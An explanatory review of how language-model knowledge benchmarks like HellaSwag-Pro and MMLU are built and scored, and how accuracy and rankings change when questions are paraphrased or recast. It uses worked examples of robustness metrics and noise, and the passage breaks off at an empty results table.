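# Language model knowledge under rephrased questions, and how variant benchmarks are built and checked

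## What is a knowledge benchmark, and what counts as asking the same thing differently?

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with an answer key, that researchers use to measure how much a language model has learned about the world. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it picks up facts about subjects such as chemistry and contract law in the process. Most knowledge benchmarks are multiple choice so that a computer can mark the answers without judging prose.

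A benchmark score is interesting only if it carries over to questions outside the benchmark, and it often carries over poorly. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewrote each of 1,600 benchmark questions in seven ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 90 percent of the originals right and 76 percent of the rewritten ones. Whether the 14-point drop reflects missing knowledge depends on how the answers are marked and whether the rewritten questions ask for the same thing.

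### HellaSwag and MMLU

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. Each question gives the start of a scene and four possible endings, and the task is to pick the most likely one. In one question, a lady walks up to a barbell, bends down and takes hold of the bar. The right ending is that she "stands and lifts the weight over her head". In the wrong endings, she swings and lands in her own arms, pulls the barbell forward, or pulls a rope attached to it.

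The wrong endings are odd because of how Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) made them for *HellaSwag*. They took scenes from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, kept the real next sentence as the right ending, and had a language model write many false ones. They then filtered the false endings in rounds. In each round, they split the questions at random, trained a classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and replaced the false endings in the other part that the classifier easily identified. They stopped once the classifier's accuracy levelled off, and human workers removed false endings that sounded realistic. People scored 95.6 percent on the resulting 70,000 questions, while the best model at the time scored 47.3 percent.

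MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), looks more like a school exam. Students collected its 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, many from practice material for real examinations such as the US medical licensing exam. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5 percent right, and experts would get an estimated 89.8 percent. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on a multilingual model, reprints one of the philosophy questions: according to Moore's "ideal utilitarianism", the right action brings about the greatest amount of what? The options are pleasure, happiness, good and virtue, and the answer marked correct is "good".

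The fact behind the Moore question can be stated in a sentence, but the barbell question relies on a loose sense of what people do with barbells, which makes it harder to tell later whether a rewritten version asks for the same knowledge. A model may not even need the scene to find the right ending. When Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, 2025) deleted the question text from HellaSwag or replaced it with filler Latin, about 68 percent of model predictions stayed the same. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, picked the right ending both with and without the scene for 64 percent of the questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. Some endings are more sensible English than their rivals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated the whole validation set and marked 85 percent of questions as having at least one utterly implausible wrong ending, and 8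 percent as having more than one acceptable answer.

### How a program marks the answers

There are two common ways to get an answer out of a model. In likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The program reads off how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable option as the answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, set out the procedure. For the barbell question it goes like this:

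1. Join the scene to the first ending and run the combined text through the model.
2. For each token of the ending (a token is a word or a piece of one), read off the probability that the model gave it, given everything before it.
3. Take the logarithms of these probabilities and add them up.
4. Do the same for the other three endings, and choose the one with the highest total.

For a question x and an option a made of tokens a₁ to aₘ, the total is

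log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

Every term is negative or zero, since a probability never exceeds 1. Longer options therefore tend to get lower totals just for being long, and the usual remedy is to divide by length. Invented numbers show what that can do:

| Ending | Total log-probability | Characters | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands and lifts the weight over her head. | −16.8 | 42 | −0.40 |
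| swings and lands in her arms. | −20.3 | 29 | −0.70 |
| pulls the barbell forward. | −13.0 | 26 | −0.50 |
| pulls a rope attached to the barbell. | −22.2 | 37 | −0.60 |

The same model gets the question wrong when scored by raw totals, where its answer is that she pulls the barbell forward, and right when scored per character.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes another distortion besides length, in which the probability of a phrase as an answer gets mixed up with its probability as ordinary English. In the Moore question, "happiness" may well be more common than "good" after "the greatest amount of", regardless of what Moore thought. One correction is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question, so that only the increase due to the question counts.

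In the procedure above, the model scores each ending without the others in the prompt. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, calls this the cloze, or fill-in-the-gap, formulation. It contrasts this with the multiple-choice formulation, where the prompt lists all the options under the letters A to D and the program compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 on MMLU this way. Both formulations count as likelihood scoring, but Gu and colleagues point out that the cloze formulation can't properly handle an option like "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

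In generation scoring, the prompt contains the scene, the four labelled endings and an instruction to choose. The model writes a reply, perhaps after some reasoning, and a program searches the reply for the chosen label and compares it with the answer key. If the program finds no label, the answer counts as wrong, even if the reasoning is good. For many commercial models, this is the only method outsiders can use, because the companies do not release the probabilities.

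Li and colleagues scored open models by length-adjusted likelihood in their main comparison, and by generation wherever a prompt asked for reasoning. Such choices can greatly affect how models rank. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models under two setups that differed in formulation and several other settings, and the second ranking was largely the reverse of the first.

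### Format, wording and task

Biderman and colleagues describe the "Key Problem" of the field. People can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem when grading answers, but it returns when someone rewrites the questions.

How hard it is to judge whether two versions of a question ask the same thing depends on what was changed. A format change might shuffle the options, write "(A)" instead of "A.", or replace "Question:" with "Q:". It keeps all the substantive wording, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning is the same.

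A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning and the answer, and someone has to judge whether it does. Paraphrase tests grew out of LAMA, a 2019 collection of subject-relation-object facts that researchers turned into fill-in-the-blank sentences. In 2021 ParaRel added several wordings for each relation. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, show how answers can vary with wording, using the painter Anne Redpath, who died in Edinburgh. In their example, a model completes "Anne Redpath expired at" with Southampton, "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London, and "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh.

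ParaRel's main measure, consistency, is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, right or wrong. The three wordings here make three pairs, none of which agree, so consistency is zero even though one answer is correct. A stricter measure counts only the subjects for which the model gives the right answer under every wording. On a cleaned-up version of the test, LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, reached 75 percent accuracy with the original LAMA wording and 43 percent on the stricter measure. Part of the inconsistency came from templates that kept the meaning but produced awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh", which affected all the models in the comparison.

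A changed-form variant goes further and sets a different task, such as finding the cause, running the scene backwards, or saying what will not happen. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, defines a variant as a valid multiple-choice question that tests the same underlying knowledge as the original but changes its formulation or the reasoning it takes. This definition is hard to apply because no instrument measures whether two questions test the same underlying knowledge, so one has to judge by reading them.

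### The barbell question in seven forms

HellaSwag-Pro has seven types of variant. Its published example applies all of them to the barbell question:

| Type | What the new question asks | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | The same scene in other words: how does it go on? | She hoists the barbell above her head |
| Reverse conversion | She lifts the weight over her head. What came before? | She walked to a barbell and gripped it |
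| Causal inference | She grips the bar and lifts it. Why? | She is exercising |
| Sentence ordering | Three shuffled sentences: which order is right? | Approach, grip, lift |
| Scenario refinement | She changes her mind and, instead of lifting, does what? | "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Negative transformation | What will the lady not do? | "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Critical testing | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout. What next? | None of the four endings |

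Li and colleagues tie the types to Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that ranks mental work from remembering up to creating. They place restatement and causal inference under understanding; reversal, refinement and negation under applying; ordering under analysing; and critical testing under evaluating. They hold that a model which truly understands a piece of knowledge should be able to use it in any of these forms. But each new form also requires some skill that the original did not, so when a model fails, we can't tell from the score alone whether it lacked the knowledge or the skill.

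Problem restatement is the only paraphrase among the seven, so anyone who can answer the original knows enough to answer the variant. However, the rule is to reword the scene and the right ending but leave the wrong endings unchanged. Under likelihood scoring, this changes the probability of the right ending for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of barbells.

The causal inference question also stays close to the original, and may well be easier, because its wrong answers include using the barbell as decoration for an event. In the sentence ordering question, grammar alone rules out two of the four orders, since "A lady" has to come before "She" and "The lady". Choosing between the other two does require the original knowledge that a person grips a bar before lifting it.

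Reverse conversion looks like the same fact read from right to left, but the likeliest ending for a scene and the likeliest scene for an ending are different quantities. By Bayes' rule, P(scene | ending) is proportional to P(ending | scene) × P(scene), so it also matters how common each scene is. And the new wrong options bring in knowledge of their own. Here they are a squat rack, a kettlebell and a bench press, and one has to know what people do with each of them. (People do lift kettlebells over their heads.)

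Negative transformation changes the task from finding the best ending to finding the worst. The variant keeps the original right answer as a wrong option, adds two more plausible actions as wrong options, and makes the least plausible ending the correct answer. A model could correctly predict what happens next and still fail the question because it mishandles the word "not". The published example is also ungrammatical. Its correct answer produces "The lady will not swings and lands in her arms", while one of the wrong options continues the sentence smoothly with "bend her knees and lift the barbell". Likelihood scoring favours fluent text, so here it works against the correct answer.

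Scenario refinement changes the facts of the scene so that a formerly wrong ending becomes right. This is a useful test of whether a model takes account of the new facts, but the knowledge that answered the original question now mostly favors a wrong ending. The example is also doubtful, because if the lady decides against lifting the barbell, she seems more likely to pull it forward than to swing into her own arms.

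Critical testing is furthest from the original because it measures how ready a model is to reject every option. The rule is to remove key details from the scene, but the example adds one, the forgotten gloves. The right answer hardly makes sense in the cloze formulation, since the model would have to rate "None of the above four options are suitable" as a likely continuation of a sentence that begins "The lady".

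Human accuracy is one piece of evidence on the other side. Three crowd workers who answered 400 of the questions averaged 96 percent on the originals and 97 percent on the variants. So most variants have an answer that people can find, and the change of form did not lower people's accuracy. This does not show that the same knowledge is enough for both forms, because people also understand "not" and "none of the above."

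### Four measures

Li and colleagues report four numbers for each model:

- Original accuracy: OA = correct answers to original questions ÷ number of original questions
- Average robust accuracy: ARA = correct answers to variants ÷ number of variants
- Robust loss: RLA = OA − ARA
- Consistent robust accuracy: CRA = original-variant pairs with both answers correct ÷ number of pairs

Take an invented test of four questions with two variants each:

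| Question | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 2 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | 0 |

The model answers three of the four original questions correctly, so OA is 75 percent. It answers four of the eight variants correctly, so ARA is 50 percent and RLA is 25 points. It answers both questions correctly in three of the eight pairs of an original and a variant, so CRA is 37.5 percent.

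That last figure equals OA times ARA (0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375) because the model's result on the original question doesn't help predict its result on a variant. In the table, the model answers half the variants correctly whether it got the original right (three of six) or wrong (one of two).

In general, let X be 1 for a pair if the original is right and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the variant. If every original has equally many variants, the average of X over all pairs is OA, the average of Y is ARA, and the average of the product XY is CRA. By the definition of covariance,

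CRA = OA × ARA + Cov(X, Y).

When success on the original is independent of success on the variant, the covariance is zero on average, so CRA equals the product on average. In a real test, chance will push CRA slightly above or below the product.

Quite different models can have the same OA and ARA. If the correct variant moves from question 4 to question 3, CRA rises to 50 percent, because the model now gets variants right only where it also gets the original right. If question 4 instead has two correct variants and question 2 has none, CRA falls to 25 percent. RLA is 25 points in all three cases. A low CRA does not by itself show that right answers fail to carry over, because a low ARA also lowers CRA. Comparing CRA with OA × ARA is a better test of whether they carry over. An equivalent test compares CRA ÷ OA (the share of variants that a model gets right when it got the original right)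 with ARA.

RLA can be misleading for models with low accuracy. A model that guesses on every question scores about 25 percent on both the originals and the variants, so its RLA is close to zero.

Li and colleagues list a CRA of 0.0015 percent for such a guesser, but this does not fit their formula. It matches 0.25⁸, the chance of guessing an original and all seven of its variants correctly. The formula counts one pair at a time, so guessing should give 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25 percent, and slightly less with the fifth option in critical testing. The smallest model in their comparison, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has a CRA of 24.6 percent, which is about four times this guessing rate but more than ten thousand times the published baseline.

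## How much do scores change when only the wording changes?

When a strong model writes the paraphrases and people confirm their quality, most language models lose about one point of accuracy or less. With weaker paraphrases, or paraphrases that nobody checked, researchers have measured losses of six to ten points. Paraphrase quality probably explains a good part of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the studies also differ in their models and benchmarks.

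An early attempt, PertEval (2024), reworded MMLU questions but also changed the format of the options, so it is hard to tell how much the wording alone affected scores. Later studies tried harder to separate the two effects.

### From ten points to almost none

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two open 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on ARC, a set of school science questions. Each model answered about 300 questions from the easy half of ARC and about 300 from the hard half, which the other model had reworded without changing the answer options. Rewording lowered Mistral's score on the easy questions from 84 to 74 percent. Mistral's score on the hard questions and Qwen's scores on both sets fell by 6 or 7 points.

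A program checked that each paraphrase wasn't empty, differed from the original and wasn't much shorter. These checks didn't test whether the meaning stayed the same, and Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had gained or lost information. The samples are also small. Suppose rewording 300 questions turned 9 percent of answers from right to wrong and 3 percent from wrong to right. The net drop would be 6 points, with a standard error of √((0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) ÷ 300), or about 2 points, so the true drop could plausibly be from 2 to 10 points.

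In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models and measured the effects of vocabulary and sentence structure separately. To change the vocabulary, they used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms while keeping technical terms. To change the structure, they used a grammar program to identify the parts of each sentence and a rule to select a change that the sentence allowed, such as active to passive. Llama then rewrote the sentence. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered the models' scores by an average of 7.7 points, and the changes of structure lowered them by 1.6.

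The paper's own example casts doubt on the larger figure. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the version with synonyms, the right answer is "Ladder of necessities", and one of the wrong answers is "Anticipation-benefit". But "hierarchy of needs" is the name of the theory, so a psychology student who knows it well might hesitate to choose "Ladder of necessities".

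Kostić and colleagues also used SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, and told Llama not to change the answer text when rewriting. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, and changes of structure lowered them by 2.7. Most of the difference between the effects of vocabulary and structure therefore disappears when the answers are left unchanged, though SQuAD is also an easier test because the passage contains the answer.

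Smaller edits with human checks have smaller effects. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make single changes to test items, and crowd workers confirmed that the edited items made sense and still had the right label. One of the tests asks whether a dialogue contradicts itself. On about 100 dialogues, neither swapping one word for a related word or idiom nor turning active sentences into passive ones changed the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Llama 3.1 by more than two points.

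*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, more than any other study. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from MMLU, HellaSwag, three sets of science questions and a reading test. The answer options kept their wording and order. Each model's answer was the option number to which it gave the highest probability.

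Lunardi and colleagues compared each model's original score with its scores on 1,000 random mixtures of wordings. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original than on the typical mixture, five did about as well and one did worse. Scores clearly tend to fall, but the size of the average loss is unclear because it depends on how they averaged the paraphrase scores. The models averaged 54 percent on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original wording, they averaged 63, 53, 53, 59, 53 and 71 percent on the six benchmarks. The plain mean of these is 58.7, which would make the loss nearly five points. Weighting each benchmark by its number of questions gives 54.7, which would make the loss less than one point.

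Their evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning is weak. As they added paraphrases of a question, the number of distinct answers from models rose in an orderly way, which they take as a sign of quality. But that number can never fall when versions are added, so bad paraphrases would give the same result. The first and fifth paraphrases were equally hard, which shows that they resemble each other but not that either resembles the original. HellaSwag's unfinished scenes pose a particular problem because the instructions told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", so it may have supplied an ending before the model under test could choose one.

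Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took more care. GPT-4o reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, in three ways: with synonyms, with a new sentence structure, and freely. Three annotators rated the paraphrases from 1 to 5, with some deliberately bad ones mixed in to keep them alert. About 98 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5. These are the results when the prompt contained no worked examples:

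| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Loss with synonyms (points) | Loss with new structure | Loss with free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
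| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −3.2 |

A negative loss means the score rose. Qwen3 8B is close in size to the models that Navarro Carranza tested, but its score fell by about half a point, while theirs fell by six or more. It is a newer model, but it was also tested on paraphrases from a much better writer.

GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning, is the exception. The 95 percent interval for its loss on the worst paraphrase type runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the loss must vary a lot between benchmarks. The gains of Llama 3.1 8B may have little to do with knowledge. The scoring program counted only answers inside a special tag. Under one setup the model scored 16 percent, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often left out the tag. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o may tidy up the language as it rewrites the questions, which would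 make them easier.

### Splitting the variance into difficulty and wording

*Brittlebench* is better known for reporting larger effects, with scores falling by up to 21 percent and the prompt accounting for up to half of the variance in a model's results. Both figures cover far more than paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues changed prompts in fifteen ways, twelve of which leave the wording mostly unchanged and instead add typos, split words, invent a persona or put the prompt in quotation marks. The quotation marks caused the largest drop, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

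The method for dividing the variance is useful for paraphrases too. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, let D be the question and P the version of it. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term measures how much the model's average result over all versions of a question differs from one question to another. It is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The second term measures how much the result varies between versions of the same question, averaged over questions. Dividing the second term by the sum of the two gives the share of the variation due to the prompt.

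An invented test has four questions, each written in four versions. A model correctly answers all four versions of the first two questions, two versions of the third and none of the fourth. Its average scores on the four questions are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and its overall accuracy is 0.625.

- Total variance: 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234
- Between versions: only the third question varies, with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average is 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625
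- Between questions: (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 4 − 0.625² = 0.172
- Share due to the prompt: 0.0625 ÷ 0.234 = 27 percent

Romanou and colleagues found a share of about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. They note that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise the share. A share of one half therefore depends on both the model and this particular mixture of typos, padding and paraphrases. The small losses in the table suggest that paraphrases contribute little to the share.

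### Do rankings survive?

The results of three studies are closer than their claims about rankings suggest. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that rankings remain stable under paraphrasing, while Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards "brittle" and Romanou and colleagues report that a single change reorders their models in 63 percent of cases.

The first two studies use Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

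τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 when the ranking stays the same and −1 when it is completely reversed. With no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ) ÷ 2. Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 28 of the 561 pairs among their 34 models were reversed on each. On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found 0.99 with changes of structure and 0.98 with synonyms. The synonyms reversed only two or three of 253 pairs, even though they lowered scores by nearly eight points.

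Two models swap places only if the higher-scoring one loses more points than the other, by more than the original gap between them. On MMLU, the models that started above 60 percent had original scores from 62 to 86 percent, and each lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points when words were replaced with synonyms. Those losses differ by at most 2.6 points, so only models with close original scores could have swapped places.

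The instability that Kostić and colleagues report comes from their other two tests. On SQuAD, tau was 0.93 with synonyms and 0.87 with changes of structure. On AMEGA, a 135-question test of medical advice, it was 0.89 and 0.87. The models' scores are much closer together on these two tests. On SQuAD, six of the 23 models have exact-match scores between 74.9 and 77.2 percent. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 76 percent is √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.35 points, so a different set of 1,000 questions from the same source could easily have put these six in a different order.

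The 63 percent in *Brittlebench* covers all fifteen kinds of prompt change and counts any reordering of the six models, however slight. For paraphrases, the average Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which also equals 1 when the order stays the same, was between 0.84 and 0.89. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers it from 1 to 0.94. Paraphrasing therefore changed the rankings about as much as two or three such swaps per benchmark, while padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks changed them about as much as six swaps.

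*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows the same pattern with different versions of the instructions. Models in the middle of the table moved several places on score changes of only 0.01 or 0.02, while the strong and weak models stayed apart. The top places are often unsettled even without rewording. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which estimates how precisely leaderboards order their models, finds several models sharing the leading tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, 13 models share that tier.

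When questions are paraphrased, a strong model still ranks above a weak one, but the order of two models that score a point apart usually changes. That order was not very reliable even with the original wording.

### Are larger models steadier?

On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. They infer that size can make a model more fragile. A simpler explanation is that small models have fewer points to lose, since a model that is practically guessing always loses close to zero.

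A fairer comparison divides the loss by the part of the score above the 25 percent that guessing would give. For three families of models, the published figures yield:

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Loss with synonyms (points) | Loss ÷ (accuracy − 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
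| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

Large models no longer appear more fragile than small ones. Gemma loses the same share at every size, and the larger Llama and Qwen models lose a somewhat smaller share than the smaller ones. On SQuAD and AMEGA, where models write their own answers and gain almost nothing by guessing, Kostić and colleagues themselves found that larger models tended to be steadier.

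If the synonyms had ruined about a sixth of the questions, we would also expect the share to be nearly constant. Models could only guess at the ruined questions, so each would lose about a sixth of its score above the guessing rate. This doesn't prove that the questions were ruined, since a real weakness common to all models could produce the same pattern. But together with the ladder of necessities, it is a reason to be careful with the 7.7 points.

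Lunardi and colleagues instead measured consistency as the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer across all six wordings. The average was 70 to 85 percent, depending on the benchmark. Among models above 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, which the researchers could not explain.

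Six of the small models probably each picked the same option number every time. In the paper's table of scores, they have almost exactly the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, averaging 24 percent. A model that always picks the same option gives perfectly steady answers when questions are reworded, but those answers don't reflect any knowledge.

Other comparisons are mixed. In *Brittlebench*, the loss from the worst type of paraphrase shrinks from 1.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 0.6 for the 8B model and 0.5 for the 32B model, which is the expected direction but a tiny effect. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found the opposite for two larger members of the family: Qwen3 30B stayed stable in 80 percent of cases and Qwen3 235B in 70 percent. Its changes included reordered facts and other alterations besides paraphrases. (*RoParQ* (2025) also compares small and medium models,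 in the course of training them to be steadier.)

Size probably helps a little, once one allows for guessing, but it is a poor predictor for any particular model.

### Other languages

In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola tested eleven open models, with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters, on questions answered in a few words instead of by multiple choice. They took 1,000 short factual questions, such as who won a certain medal in 1952, and had three large models reword them in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. The rewordings included full questions, chatty messages and bare search terms.

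The researchers read 150 rewordings in English and 150 in Italian and judged about 95 percent to be equivalent to the original. For the other languages they used a model, which judged about 93 percent of the Chinese and Japanese rewordings equivalent. The failures included a Chinese rewording that changed a river's course into an academic course, and questions that gave away the answer.

Their measure, semantic coherence, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the similarity between answers to the same question. It doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Averaged over the eleven models, the published scores are 51.4 for English, 51.1 for Vietnamese, 50.5 for Chinese, 49.8 for Japanese, 49.6 for German and 49.3 for Italian. On average, then, scores are hardly lower in other languages than in English, though individual models vary more between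 languages. Qwen3 4B ranges from 46.7 in Italian to 56.5 in Vietnamese. Campese and Lauriola suggest that the simple word forms of Vietnamese make it easier to be coherent, but concede that other models don't show this advantage.

Accuracy depends on language. Qwen3 235B answered 47 percent of the English questions correctly and 33 percent of the Japanese ones. Its coherence was 55 in English and 52 in Japanese, so a model can evidently be about as consistent in a language in which it knows, or can recall, much less.

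The correlation between model size and coherence was 0.42 across all languages and 0.49 for English alone. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, which requires a correlation above about 0.60 with only eleven models. Within the Qwen3 family, coherence rose with size up to the 80-billion-parameter model, then fell for the largest.

### Asking the same question twice

A model may give different answers to a question even when the wording is identical. It normally chooses each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. Researchers can make it choose the most likely token every time, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which identical requests still produced different answers.

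The variation can be large on hard questions. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a test of 100 mathematics questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 294 of 2,000 runs but solved 44 of the questions at least once. If each question had 20 runs, the model was right about a third of the time on those 44 (294 ÷ 880).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, whatever the wording. If a researcher asks the original once and a paraphrase once, the chance that exactly one answer is right is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. These mismatches come from random variation in the model's answers, so a researcher who attributes them to wording will overstate its effect.

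Random variation makes OA and ARA less precise but doesn't push either up or down, so it doesn't create a robust loss on average. It does affect measures that compare results question by question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that average accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, while the share of questions that flipped between right and wrong reached more than 23 percent. That share means little without knowing how many questions would have flipped if the wording had stayed the same.

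Scoring a model on the worst of several paraphrases makes this problem worse. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that cause errors, and counts failures among the questions that the tested model first answered correctly. Larger models failed less often on a single paraphrase but still failed on the worst of five. However, the imaginary model above would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of making at least one mistake if it were given the same wording five more times.

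The remedy is to ask each wording several times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the model's true chances of answering correctly under two wordings, and suppose a researcher runs each K times and compares the shares of correct answers. The expected squared difference between the two shares is

(p₁ − p₂)² + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ K + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ K.

Only the first term is due to wording. If both chances are 0.8, the noise terms add up to 0.32 for a single run and 0.032 for ten.

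The variance formula in *Brittlebench* needs a third term for the same reason. With R for the run, the full version is

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_PR[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_DP[Var_R(Y | D, P)],

for difficulty, wording (or any other change to the prompt) and chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they can't separate the last two, and they describe their prompt share as an upper bound.

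Some recent work outside knowledge testing includes a control for random variation. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies changes to medical prompts, first repeats the unchanged prompt to measure the "sampling-noise floor", then tests whether a change moves the answers by more than that. *JudgeSense* (2026) does something similar for models that grade other models' work, and finds that paraphrasing the instructions lowers agreement by more than repetition alone would explain. It also shows that noise can hide an effect of wording, because a model that often disagrees with itself on identical prompts has little agreement left for a paraphrase to reduce.

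Running each question several times costs more money but makes score comparisons much more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from variation in a model's answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, averaging over repeated runs reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning should apply when comparing one model's scores under two wordings.

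Lunardi and colleagues, Kostić and colleagues and Navarro Carranza all had their models choose the most likely answer, so random sampling can't explain most of the flips they found. But this setting hides how close the decision was. A model that gives one option a probability of 41 percent and another 40 percent will pick the first every time, until some trivial change to the prompt reverses their order. Such a flip is a sign that the model was unsure, and an extra space might have caused it as easily as a paraphrase.

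### Models released in 2026

No published study seems to have tested a model released in 2026 on a paraphrased knowledge benchmark. The newest models in *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests models' choices rather than their knowledge. It gives them dilemmas, such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and records how often they put the living creature first. On 262 prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 14.7 percent of its responses with the original wording and 11.7 percent with a paraphrase. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from −6.3 to +0.3 points, and none of the four models in the comparison shifted reliably. Two judges had to approve each paraphrase, and each model answered it four times, which is more control than most of the knowledge studies had.

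## How much do scores change when the same knowledge must be used in another way?

Scores fall much further when the task changes than when only the wording does. On HellaSwag-Pro, the benchmark with the seven barbell variants, the 29 models in the main comparison lost between 13 and 27 points on average, whereas good paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about one point. It is harder to tell how much of this loss reflects missing knowledge, because a model's result on the original question hardly helps to predict its result on a variant.

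### Results on HellaSwag-Pro

Li and colleagues took 800 English questions from HellaSwag and 800 Chinese ones that Alibaba's model Qwen-Max had written in the same style. Each has seven variants, one of each type, which makes 11,200. They tested 41 models from 2023 and 2024 with nine kinds of prompt. These are the results for the simplest prompt, which contains just the question:

| | OA (%) | ARA (%) | RLA (points) | CRA (%) |
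|---|---|---|---|---|
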